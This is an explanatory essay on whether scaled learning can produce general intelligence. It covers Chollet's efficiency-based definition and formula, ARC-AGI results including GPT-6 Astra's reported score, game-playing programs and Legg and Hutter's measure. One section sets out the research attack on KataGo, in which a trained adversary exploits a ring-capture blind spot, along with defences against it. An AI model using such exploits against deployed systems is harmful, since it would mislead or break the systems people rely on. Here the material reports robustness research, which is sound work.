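# Does general intelligence need more than scaled learning? The arguments of Chollet and others, and their bearing on AI forecasts

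## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single AI system that can do, or learn to do, the whole range of things people do. The usual contrast is with a narrow system, such as a chess program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. The large AI companies have pursued AGI mostly by building bigger models and training them on more data. François Chollet, a French AI researcher, and a number of others argue that this approach will not produce AGI. In their view, intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently, and a system can acquire any number of skills without having that ability. Many of them also concluded that AGI is a long-term research goal.

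On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" and told reporters he personally believes the company has reached AGI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 among its headline results. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can play unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, makes the test and measured the score itself, using the more generous of its two set-ups. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation called the model a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the test that a top score would not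 be proof of AGI.

The participants in this exchange disagree about what the number is evidence of, though none of them disputed the number itself. The answer depends on how these systems work and on what "AGI" means.

### Networks, training and scale

A neural network turns an input into an answer through many steps of simple arithmetic. The input is a set of numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture or codes that stand for words. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The last layer produces the answer. The stored numbers are called parameters, and they start out random. To train the network, developers give it an example, measure how far its output is from the correct one, and use an algorithm to adjust every parameter slightly in the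 direction that reduces the error. After a very large number of these steps, the network can do the task without anyone having written rules for it.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it) over a very large body of text. This quantity is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. Predicting well takes grammar, many facts and at least some of the patterns in which people reason. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions. Developers then usually freeze the parameters, so a model in use does not change from one conversation to the next.

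Scaling means adding parameters, data and computing power while leaving the method mostly unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before but more than a hundred times as many parameters, at 175 billion. The growth has continued. According to Fried, OpenAI described Astra's training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 graphics processors at one site in Texas.

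GPT-3 also drew wide attention to a surprising ability called in-context learning. If a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt (the text the model receives), the model often continues the pattern. Given "tar becomes rat, pots becomes stop, live becomes", for example, a capable model writes "evil". The model's parameters don't change, and the effect ends with the conversation. One of the main questions in the dispute is whether this counts as learning. The model may have worked out the rule from the two examples, or its pretraining data may have contained so much reversed spelling that the examples only triggered an ability it already had.

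A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically give it problems with checkable answers and adjust its parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The model then uses more computing power on harder questions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes base language models, which answer in a single pass, from reasoning systems, whose scores typically rise with thinking time and then level off.

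Reasoning models make it harder to say what counts as scaling. They use far more computing power per question, which looks like scaling, but they do so because of a change in method. OpenAI attributes Astra to "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. So a critic who said in 2023 that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough, and a defender who said that the companies would succeed anyway, could both cite the same model as evidence that they were right.

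### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition is based on output. It requires breadth (most valuable work) and autonomy (no person directing each step), but does not specify how the system acquired its abilities.

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability of a system to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By this definition, how much knowledge and practice a system needed to perform a task matters far more than its output on that task. Chollet turned the idea into a formal measure in 2019.

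A system could meet one definition and not the other. Suppose a company trains a system on the records of every large occupation, from bookkeeping to radiology, until it outperforms people at most paid work without supervision. It meets OpenAI's definition. Then a government introduces a new kind of tax, with its own forms and rules. A human accountant reads the guidance, works through a dozen cases and can handle the tax within a week. The system keeps making mistakes until its developers collect a hundred thousand completed returns and retrain it. By the foundation's definition it is not AGI, however much other work it does. Conversely, a system that learned everything as fast as a person, but had not yet been taught a trade, would meet the foundation's definition but not OpenAI's.

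Astra's results hint at this second pattern. Business Standard compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a multi-step workflow. The gap is weak evidence, because the two percentages are not on the same scale and neither test is equivalent to the definition it resembles. Still, it is the opposite of what the critics' view would suggest, since a system with plenty of stored skill and little ability to learn should do better at office work than at games it has never seen.

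ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the definition by work. It grants that automating most valuable work is "a useful goal" but calls it an incorrect measure of intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at any task they choose. A high score then reflects what the developers put in, and reveals little about how the system would handle a problem they did not foresee. This is a fair point about intelligence, but it bears less obviously on consequences. Someone who wants to know when machines will take over a profession cares whether they can do the work, however they acquired the skill.

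OpenAI has not used its own definition consistently. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman linked the start of the AGI era to Astra's ability to operate a computer, and that he said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once predicted. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. An announcement on such loose terms is hard to refute, so it settles little. The charter's definition is the one worth testing against evidence, since it at least names something measurable.

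### The argument in four premises

The critics' case, taken as far as the conclusion that AGI is a long way off, has four premises:

1. General intelligence requires some ability, X.
2. Present systems lack X.
3. More scale will not produce X.
4. Finding what does produce X will take long.

An early, blunt version of the claim comes from ARC Prize (2024), the announcement of a competition that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched that June. They defined general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and argued that LLMs lack it because these models memorise patterns of reasoning from their training data and apply them in similar contexts. More scale, they wrote, "will not enable LLMs to learn new skills", and the field needs new architectures or algorithms that let a system learn while it is solving a task. These claims cover the first three premises.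 They were more careful about timing, and rejected the assumption that AGI was imminent because "no one knows how to build AGI".

Critics disagree about what X is. For Chollet it is efficient learning of new skills. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, emphasizes a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. Others point to continual learning, which means retaining and building on what one learns in use, or to inventing ideas for problems nobody has posed. These claims are separate, so evidence against one may not count against the others. A perfect score on unfamiliar games bears directly on Chollet's X but hardly at all on whether a model can learn a job over six months. The variety also creates a risk that critics will switch to another X each time a system succeeds, which would make their position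 impossible to disprove.

The definition of AGI determines whether the premise that general intelligence requires X needs evidence. If AGI means learning as efficiently as a human, it requires efficient learning by definition. If AGI means outperforming humans at most valuable work, the premise is a factual claim that enough of this work is new enough, often enough, for stored skill to fail. That may be true, but it has to be shown. A forecast of AGI under the foundation's definition is therefore not a forecast of when machines will do most jobs, though readers often treat it as one.

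The claim that present systems lack X refers to the systems available when it was made. Chollet and Knoop made it about the LLMs of mid-2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a later round of the competition, renewed it for reasoning models, whose performance it describes as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reason well where their training data covered the subject and poorly elsewhere. A few months later, the ARC Prize foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of how 458 people played the ARC-AGI-3 games, opened with "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt". A system that fails at something ordinary people manage lacks some ability that they have. If a later system succeeds, that piece of evidence is gone, but the success does not prove that the system has every ability people have. The foundation's refusal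 to call Astra AGI is consistent with this, although the foundation now has one less piece of evidence that AGI has not been reached.

The premise is strongest when "scale" means pretraining alone. In its favour, *ARC Prize 2025* reports that networks with no pretraining and only 7 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3, reached competitive scores on the foundation's puzzles. At least on those puzzles, a good method could make up for a great deal of size. But if "scale" means everything the large companies do, including reinforcement learning, long reasoning and whatever they add next year, the premise becomes the claim that no method they find will work, which nothing in the argument supports.

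Premise 4, that the search will take long, does not follow from the other three. They establish only that something is missing and that making models larger will not supply it. How long the search takes depends on how many pieces are missing, whether anyone already has a promising candidate, and how many researchers are looking and with how much money. The statement "No one knows how to build AGI" was compatible with someone finding out the next year. Chollet and Knoop evidently thought the pace could change, since they offered more than a million dollars in prizes to speed up the search.

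### The opposing view

People who expect AGI soon rarely claim that current models already have everything it requires. They argue mainly that scaling has produced broad abilities before that nobody designed. For example, OpenAI did not build a module for in-context learning into GPT-3; the ability grew stronger as models trained to predict text grew larger. Someone who listed in 2018 what language models lacked, and concluded that each item needed its own breakthrough, would have been wrong about several of them. On this view, critics must explain why the ability they consider missing should differ from the ones that did appear.

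Where scale has not been enough, researchers have often found the missing method quickly and built it in. Users first got models to reason step by step by asking for it in the prompt, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers then trained models to do it without being asked. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the ARC Prize Foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses, the software that feeds a model observations and stores its notes, to be built into models too. The search for such methods may also be getting faster, because AI now takes part in it. OpenAI said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

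The two camps disagree less about the need for new ideas than their slogans suggest. Chollet and Knoop wrote in 2024 that the leading labs publicly promote scale but "quietly believe new ideas are needed", and that the labs are betting on finding those ideas in-house. If that is right, much of the dispute over scale is about public relations, and the camps mainly disagree about how soon the ideas will come.

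So far, the record here favours the optimists. In June 2024 the foundation said that progress towards AGI had stalled. That December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which the foundation called a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (Fortune, 2024). In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's result came less than six months later.

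Critics have two replies. First, the emergence of one ability from scale doesn't guarantee that the next will emerge the same way, particularly if the earlier successes came from wider coverage in the training data. Second, a public test with a prize attracts effort, so a company can close the gap on the test sooner than the gap in the ability it is meant to measure. *ARC Prize 2025* lends the second reply some support because it reports new forms of contamination, meaning that test material or something close to it has reached the training data. But neither reply gives a reason to expect the remaining search for X to be long. For that, a critic needs an estimate of how hard X is to find, and the two occasions when the foundation's own tests exposed a large gap give little support for a high estimate.

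## Game-playing programs

The oldest version of the critics' argument is about chess. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a program that could beat the best human players would need most of what people call thinking. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, reasoning, search and several kinds of learning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with search and very little else on Newell's list. Programs of its type score a position by adding up features that experts have chosen and weighted, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. They search an enormous number of continuations for the move that leads to the best score against the best replies.

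Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that Deep Blue's builders learned almost nothing except how to make a chess program, since neither the program nor the know-how carried over beyond similar board games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, but a machine can play well without that ability. Chollet writes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

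Defenders of AI have long complained that as soon as a machine can do a task, critics declare that the task doesn't require intelligence. Chollet answers that no single task was ever the right test, because what matters is learning across many tasks that neither the system nor its developers knew beforehand. This answer is fair for Deep Blue, which people programmed by hand, but less obviously so for programs that learn.

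### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of a game and random parameters. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training loop that works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v, between −1 (loss) and +1 (win).
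2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and those it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because it comes from looking ahead.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result, z.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce (z − v)² − **π**·log **p**, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's first guess towards the move choices that the search arrived at.

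A better network improves the search, which gives the network better training targets. The opponent is always as strong as the program, so the games never become too easy or too hard.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and later played 100 games against it without losing one. The same algorithm, with nearly the same settings, also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that "it is possible to be general *and* strong". The method is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays Go cannot play chess. Chollet noted in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. In 2022, DeepMind adapted it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, but this required a new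 training run on another precisely specified problem.

The four hours understate how much AlphaZero practised, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. The full chess run took 44 million games and the Go run 21 million. A person who played ten games of chess every day for thirty years would finish about 110,000, or one four-hundredth of AlphaZero's chess total.

OpenAI Five needed far more. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base while seeing only part of the map. Each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program played against its current version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. The algorithm made actions more likely if they led to more reward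 than expected, with extra rewards along the way for things like collecting resources. The program used no look-ahead search.

OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months, according to OpenAI (2019). Brockman estimated that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional, according to a 2018 report from The Verge copied at thevergetoday.pages.dev. By those figures, OpenAI Five had about 20,000 to 33,000 times as much practice as a person needs to become a professional.

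OpenAI had expected to need new algorithmic ideas for Dota, but found that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Supporters of scaling can see this as a success, but Chollet sees the reliance on scale as a problem, and his measure of intelligence counts the experience a system uses against it. He points out that even a lookup table could master any video game by copying the action from the most similar stored situation, if it stored enough of them.

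### OpenAI Five against the public

When it announced the project, OpenAI said it hoped systems that solve complex video games "will be highly general, with applications outside of games". In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. The match used only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had spent several weeks trying to extend the program to 25 heroes. The program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, but did not learn fast enough to reach professional level before the match. To its developers' surprise, it did generalise to playing alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself.

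Five days after the match, OpenAI let anyone play against the program over the internet to find out whether people could exploit it. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games in four days and won 42. OpenAI Five's wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, but excluding these only lowers its win rate from 99.4% to 99.0%. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Players shared what they had learned and catalogued the program's weaknesses. By the end, 29 teams had won at least once, and one had won ten games.

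OpenAI Five had already shown some weaknesses the year before. At an August 2018 exhibition, the human team won the one game in which the audience picked OpenAI Five's heroes and deliberately chose badly. The Wire reported that the professionals who beat it later that month exploited its tendency to keep its heroes together when they should have spread out.

Chollet cites the public games as evidence that the program was "very brittle", because players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. This seems too strong. The team with ten wins may have found a reliable method, but 99% of the teams never won. Brockman drew the opposite conclusion, that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. Four days of people trying things by hand is weak evidence for either view, and a more systematic search in a different game found a much worse weakness.

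### The attack on Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it improved.

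The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which found a deeper flaw. This adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

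This adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary ranked as a novice on a public server and lost to a beginner on the research team.

Because the attack relies on a general shape rather than an exact sequence of moves, people can learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a top KataGo-based program without computer help. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose. Others have since used the attack against several more Go programs. It requires a competent player, who must hold enough of the rest of the board for the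 capture to decide the game.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New adversary | Continuations per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
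| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of network (a vision transformer) | A variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made new attacks harder to find, and the retrained programs rarely lost to attacks they had practised against. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of its games once the defended program examined 4,096 continuations. But a ring of a different size, or with a different group inside it, often made the programs vulnerable again. Tseng and colleagues note that a person can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trap. The change of network ruled out the explanation that KataGo's usual design focuses too much on local patterns. Tseng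 and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake.

This is much better evidence for the critics than the Dota games. KataGo plays Go better than any person, yet it lacks a concept that beginners pick up in minutes. The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the adversary could practise indefinitely against an opponent that never changed. A human champion who forgot every loss might have exploitable habits too. But people do remember, and a professional who lost this way twice would work out why. KataGo's parameters stay fixed during play, so it loses the same way until its developer retrains it.

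### The first-step fallacy

The general form of the argument is older than any of these programs. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI researchers of a "first step fallacy", treating an early success as evidence that the whole project will succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus popularized the term, and his *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) explains that such thinking "has the idea of a successful last step built in". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

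Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, made this the first of four fallacies that she blames for the field's cycles of optimism and disappointment. Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Her four are:

1. Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on one task is a step towards AGI.
2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. In fact Go turned out to be easier to automate than walking down a crowded pavement.
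3. A program or test has the human ability that its name suggests. A high score on a "reading comprehension" test, for example, need not mean that the system comprehends what it reads.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain, and one can separate it from the body and the emotions.

The second fallacy explains why Deep Blue impressed people so much. The fourth is the most speculative, and game-playing programs provide little evidence about it.

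The first-step fallacy is a real logical error, so beating Kasparov did not show that AGI was near, but it didn't show that AGI was far away either. The monkey comparison is persuasive because everyone knows how people got to the moon, and that climbing trees had no part in it. Nobody knows the route to AGI comparably well, so the comparison assumes what it is supposed to prove.

Sceptics can also be wrong about what the obstacles are. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since beaten human beginners at the game.

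### Whether the argument applies to language models

GPT-3 has held up worst of Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps. Deep Blue's hand-tuned scoring led to better chess programs, while GPT-3's design led, after a few more generations and new training methods, to models that use a single set of parameters to write software, translate and solve mathematical problems.

AlphaZero's training objective was the same as its task, winning at Go. A language model also has a single objective, predicting the next token, but the text it predicts includes proofs, contracts, recipes and chess commentary, each of which calls for different knowledge. Training on one objective therefore gives a language model more than one skill. A model such as GPT-6 Astra can also attempt a game it has never seen, whereas AlphaZero and OpenAI Five had to be trained on a game before they could play it.

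The objection about experience still applies to language models. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. Someone who read eight hours a day for fifty years would read roughly 2 billion words, about a hundredth of that. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on some 15 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 lifetimes of such reading. The ratio is less extreme than OpenAI Five's, and the experience is spread over thousands of subjects instead of one game. But a language model may still be a very large collection of narrow skills. Chollet anticipated this when he wrote that testing a system on more tasks is still testing skill if its developers know the tasks in advance. The objection applies more directly to reasoning models, because their training on checkable problems resembles AlphaZero's, and developers can generate nearly unlimited practice in such fields.

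Tseng and colleagues cite work showing that language models, like game-playing programs, have hidden weaknesses and fail badly on inputs designed to break them. Most language models in use also have frozen parameters, as KataGo does. These weaknesses are a good reason to doubt the models' reliability, but a weaker reason to deny that they are general, since people are general and still fall for optical illusions and confidence tricks.

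In 2019 Chollet left open the possibility that methods derived from deep learning would one day generalise much better, but he insisted that beating people at a game could not prove that they did.

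## Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet thinks that proving a system is intelligent would require measuring how efficiently it learns. In much of his 2019 paper, he tries to define this efficiency precisely enough to compare machines with one another and with people.

Chollet starts from two older ideas of the goal of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described the goal in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder, had a goal closer to making machines that can handle tasks that are new to them and that nobody prepared them for. Chollet argues that the field mostly pursued Minsky's goal, and so produced many systems that do such tasks without being intelligent.

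In one of Chollet's examples, an engineer studies an IQ-test puzzle, works out the solution and writes a program that produces it. The program gets the puzzle right every time, but the insight came from the engineer, who could have applied the same thinking to many other problems. Chollet calls the program "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" on which someone writes down a proof.

A program that learns from data may be intelligent, but its skill doesn't show that it is. Developers can produce skill by building in knowledge, as IBM did for Deep Blue, or by giving the program practice, as OpenAI did for Dota. Chollet therefore wants a measure of intelligence that takes built-in knowledge and practice into account.

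### Levels of generalisation

Generalisation means coping with situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes four levels of it:

- **None.** A noughts-and-crosses program that has checked every possible position never meets anything uncertain.
- **Local.** The system handles new cases of a known task, given plenty of examples. An image classifier that has trained on thousands of labelled cats and dogs can label new photos of cats and dogs.
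- **Broad.** The system copes with a whole category of related tasks, including situations its developers could not have foreseen. A household robot would qualify if it could walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met, across a wide range of subjects. In 2019 the only examples were people and possibly some other animals.

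Chollet placed the deep learning of 2019 at the local level, and doubted that even the most advanced AI systems had reached the broad one. He was still pessimistic about scale six years later, when he wrote in the abstract of a talk that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet 2025, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*). GPT-6 Astra can play games it has never seen, which makes it hard to describe as merely local. But the levels have no numerical boundaries, so two people can place the same system at different levels without either being wrong.

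A situation can also be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. Some researchers tested game-playing programs on randomly generated levels. The programs had never seen those levels, but their developers had the generator and could produce as much practice material as they liked. Chollet calls success in such cases system-centric generalisation. He is more interested in developer-aware generalisation, where neither the system nor its developers have met the situation before. People pass this stricter test too, if evolution counts as their developer, because they cope with a modern world that their distant ancestors never encountered.

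### The formula

Chollet divides a learner into an "intelligent system", which does the learning, and a "skill program", which the system produces to do the task. For a game-playing network, the system is the untrained network together with its training algorithm, and the skill program is the frozen network that training produces. During training, the system responds to situations, receives feedback and updates itself. This sequence is its curriculum. The final skill program then handles new situations without further help from the system, and its average total score is its skill, θ.

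He then measures knowledge, practice and difficulty in a common unit from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million random coin flips almost always have high complexity, because no program that outputs them is much shorter than a list of the flips. The relative complexity H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. It is small if t already contains most of s.

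Let S be the shortest program that does the task to the required standard. The three main quantities are all fractions of its length, H(S).

Generalisation difficulty depends on how far the training situations fall short of revealing the solution. Let R be the shortest program that performs perfectly on those situations. Then

difficulty = H(S | R, the system at the start) / H(S)

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after combining the simplest rule that fits the training data with everything the system started with. Chollet describes it as the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained. If the simplest rule also works in the evaluation, the difficulty is zero.

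The simplest rule that fits past data can fail on new cases, because it discards whatever was not needed to fit that data, and some of that may turn out to matter. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. In the training data, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", and about the simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, is labelled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Chollet also remarks that a ten-year-old who had learned only how to obtain the most sweets would not be well educated.

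Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

priors = [H(S) − H(S | the system at the start)] / H(S)

Chollet's definition counts a system's prior knowledge only if it is relevant to the task. Knowing French barely lowers a system's score for learning chess, because French contains no information about how to play chess.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. At each step it equals

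H(S | the system now) − H(S | the system now, the new data)

A system's experience is the total over all steps, divided by H(S). Repeating a lesson adds nothing once the system has absorbed it. Suppose a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 steps of a 100-step course, and a slow one needs all 100. The formula counts 10 steps for the fast learner, even if it completes the course, and 100 for the slow one. Experience, unlike priors, can exceed 1, because a slow learner can receive the same information many times before absorbing it.

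The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then

average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A system that succeeds only some of the time therefore gets a lower score. The factor θ is the required skill, and ω is the value the measurer places on achieving it. A second version of the formula replaces the required skill with the highest skill the system can reach. Under Chollet's definition, a system is more intelligent if it gains more new skill from the same prior knowledge and practice, provided that the tasks are valuable and involve some uncertainty.

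### A worked example

The effect of the denominator is easiest to see with a single task. If ω · θ is 1 and one curriculum has probability 1, the score is difficulty / (priors + experience). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavily trained | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Quick learner | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
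| Preloaded by its developers | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All three systems reach the same skill, so an ordinary leaderboard would show a tie. But the quick learner's score is four times as high as the others' because it needed only a quarter of the information. The other two systems score the same, whether the extra 0.6 came from training data or from the developers, because both count as information used to reach that skill.

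The example holds difficulty fixed for simplicity. In the full formula, difficulty is what remains after accounting for the system's starting knowledge. A system that starts with 0.7 of the solution can face a difficulty of at most 0.3, so the preloaded system would score no more than 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. Priors therefore lower the score twice, by reducing the numerator and increasing the denominator. A system that starts with the whole solution, as an expert might, scores zero however well it performs, because the formula measures learning and the system has nothing left to learn on that task.

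### Core knowledge and the human scope

A fair comparison between a machine and a person requires some idea of what the person starts with. Chollet rejects the view that the mind is a blank slate, and also the view that it is a collection of special-purpose programs. He relies on the theory of core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke helped to develop. According to this theory, people are born with basic assumptions in four areas, or acquire them very early:

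- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only through contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Chollet concedes that psychologists haven't settled the exact list, but he argues that a test of general intelligence should state which priors it assumes, and should assume only these. The abstract puzzles he published with the paper therefore use coloured grids and no words. As ARC Prize explains, a test in English would handicap any AI without extensive training on text, and any person who doesn't speak English.

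Chollet's choice of tasks is also human-centred, which he defends with the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm can do better than chance only if its assumptions suit the problems it faces, so no learner can be good at everything. Chollet acknowledges that the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, most of which would never arise in our universe. He uses it mainly to show that priors make learning possible.

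His other argument is that the mind, like the body, is adaptable only within limits. Human bodies evolved largely for life on the African savannah, yet they can climb Everest and swim the Channel. They would still die almost anywhere in the universe outside Earth. As for the mind, people are very good at finding a short route through all the points in a small set, probably because the problem resembles ordinary navigation. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules, always going to the farthest remaining point. People can also pack shapes in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but effectively cannot in four.

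Chollet concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree within some range of tasks, and that the range of human tasks is the only one anyone can currently specify and care about. A system could be more intelligent than people by learning more efficiently within that range or by covering a wider one.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had tried to do without the human reference point. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) imagines an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Its intelligence is

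Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit in the length of that program halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They reason that intelligent agents expect the world to be simple until they learn otherwise, so agents that do this should score higher on average.

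Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the program is useless in the rest. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, gets the maximum score, but no real computer could run it.

Chollet would also give Deep Blue a low score, but his reason would be that it learned nothing. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent earns as much reward from knowledge its developers built in as from knowledge it acquired itself. Practice lowers its score only by the reward it misses while it is still learning. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses, whereas Chollet uses human abilities to set the scale.

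Legg and Hutter's approach also depends on a choice, though it looks more objective. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Their weighting is odd for practical purposes, because most of the score comes from tiny artificial environments that nobody would build a machine to operate in. Chollet's ω is openly subjective, so people can at least see the choice and argue about it.

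### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

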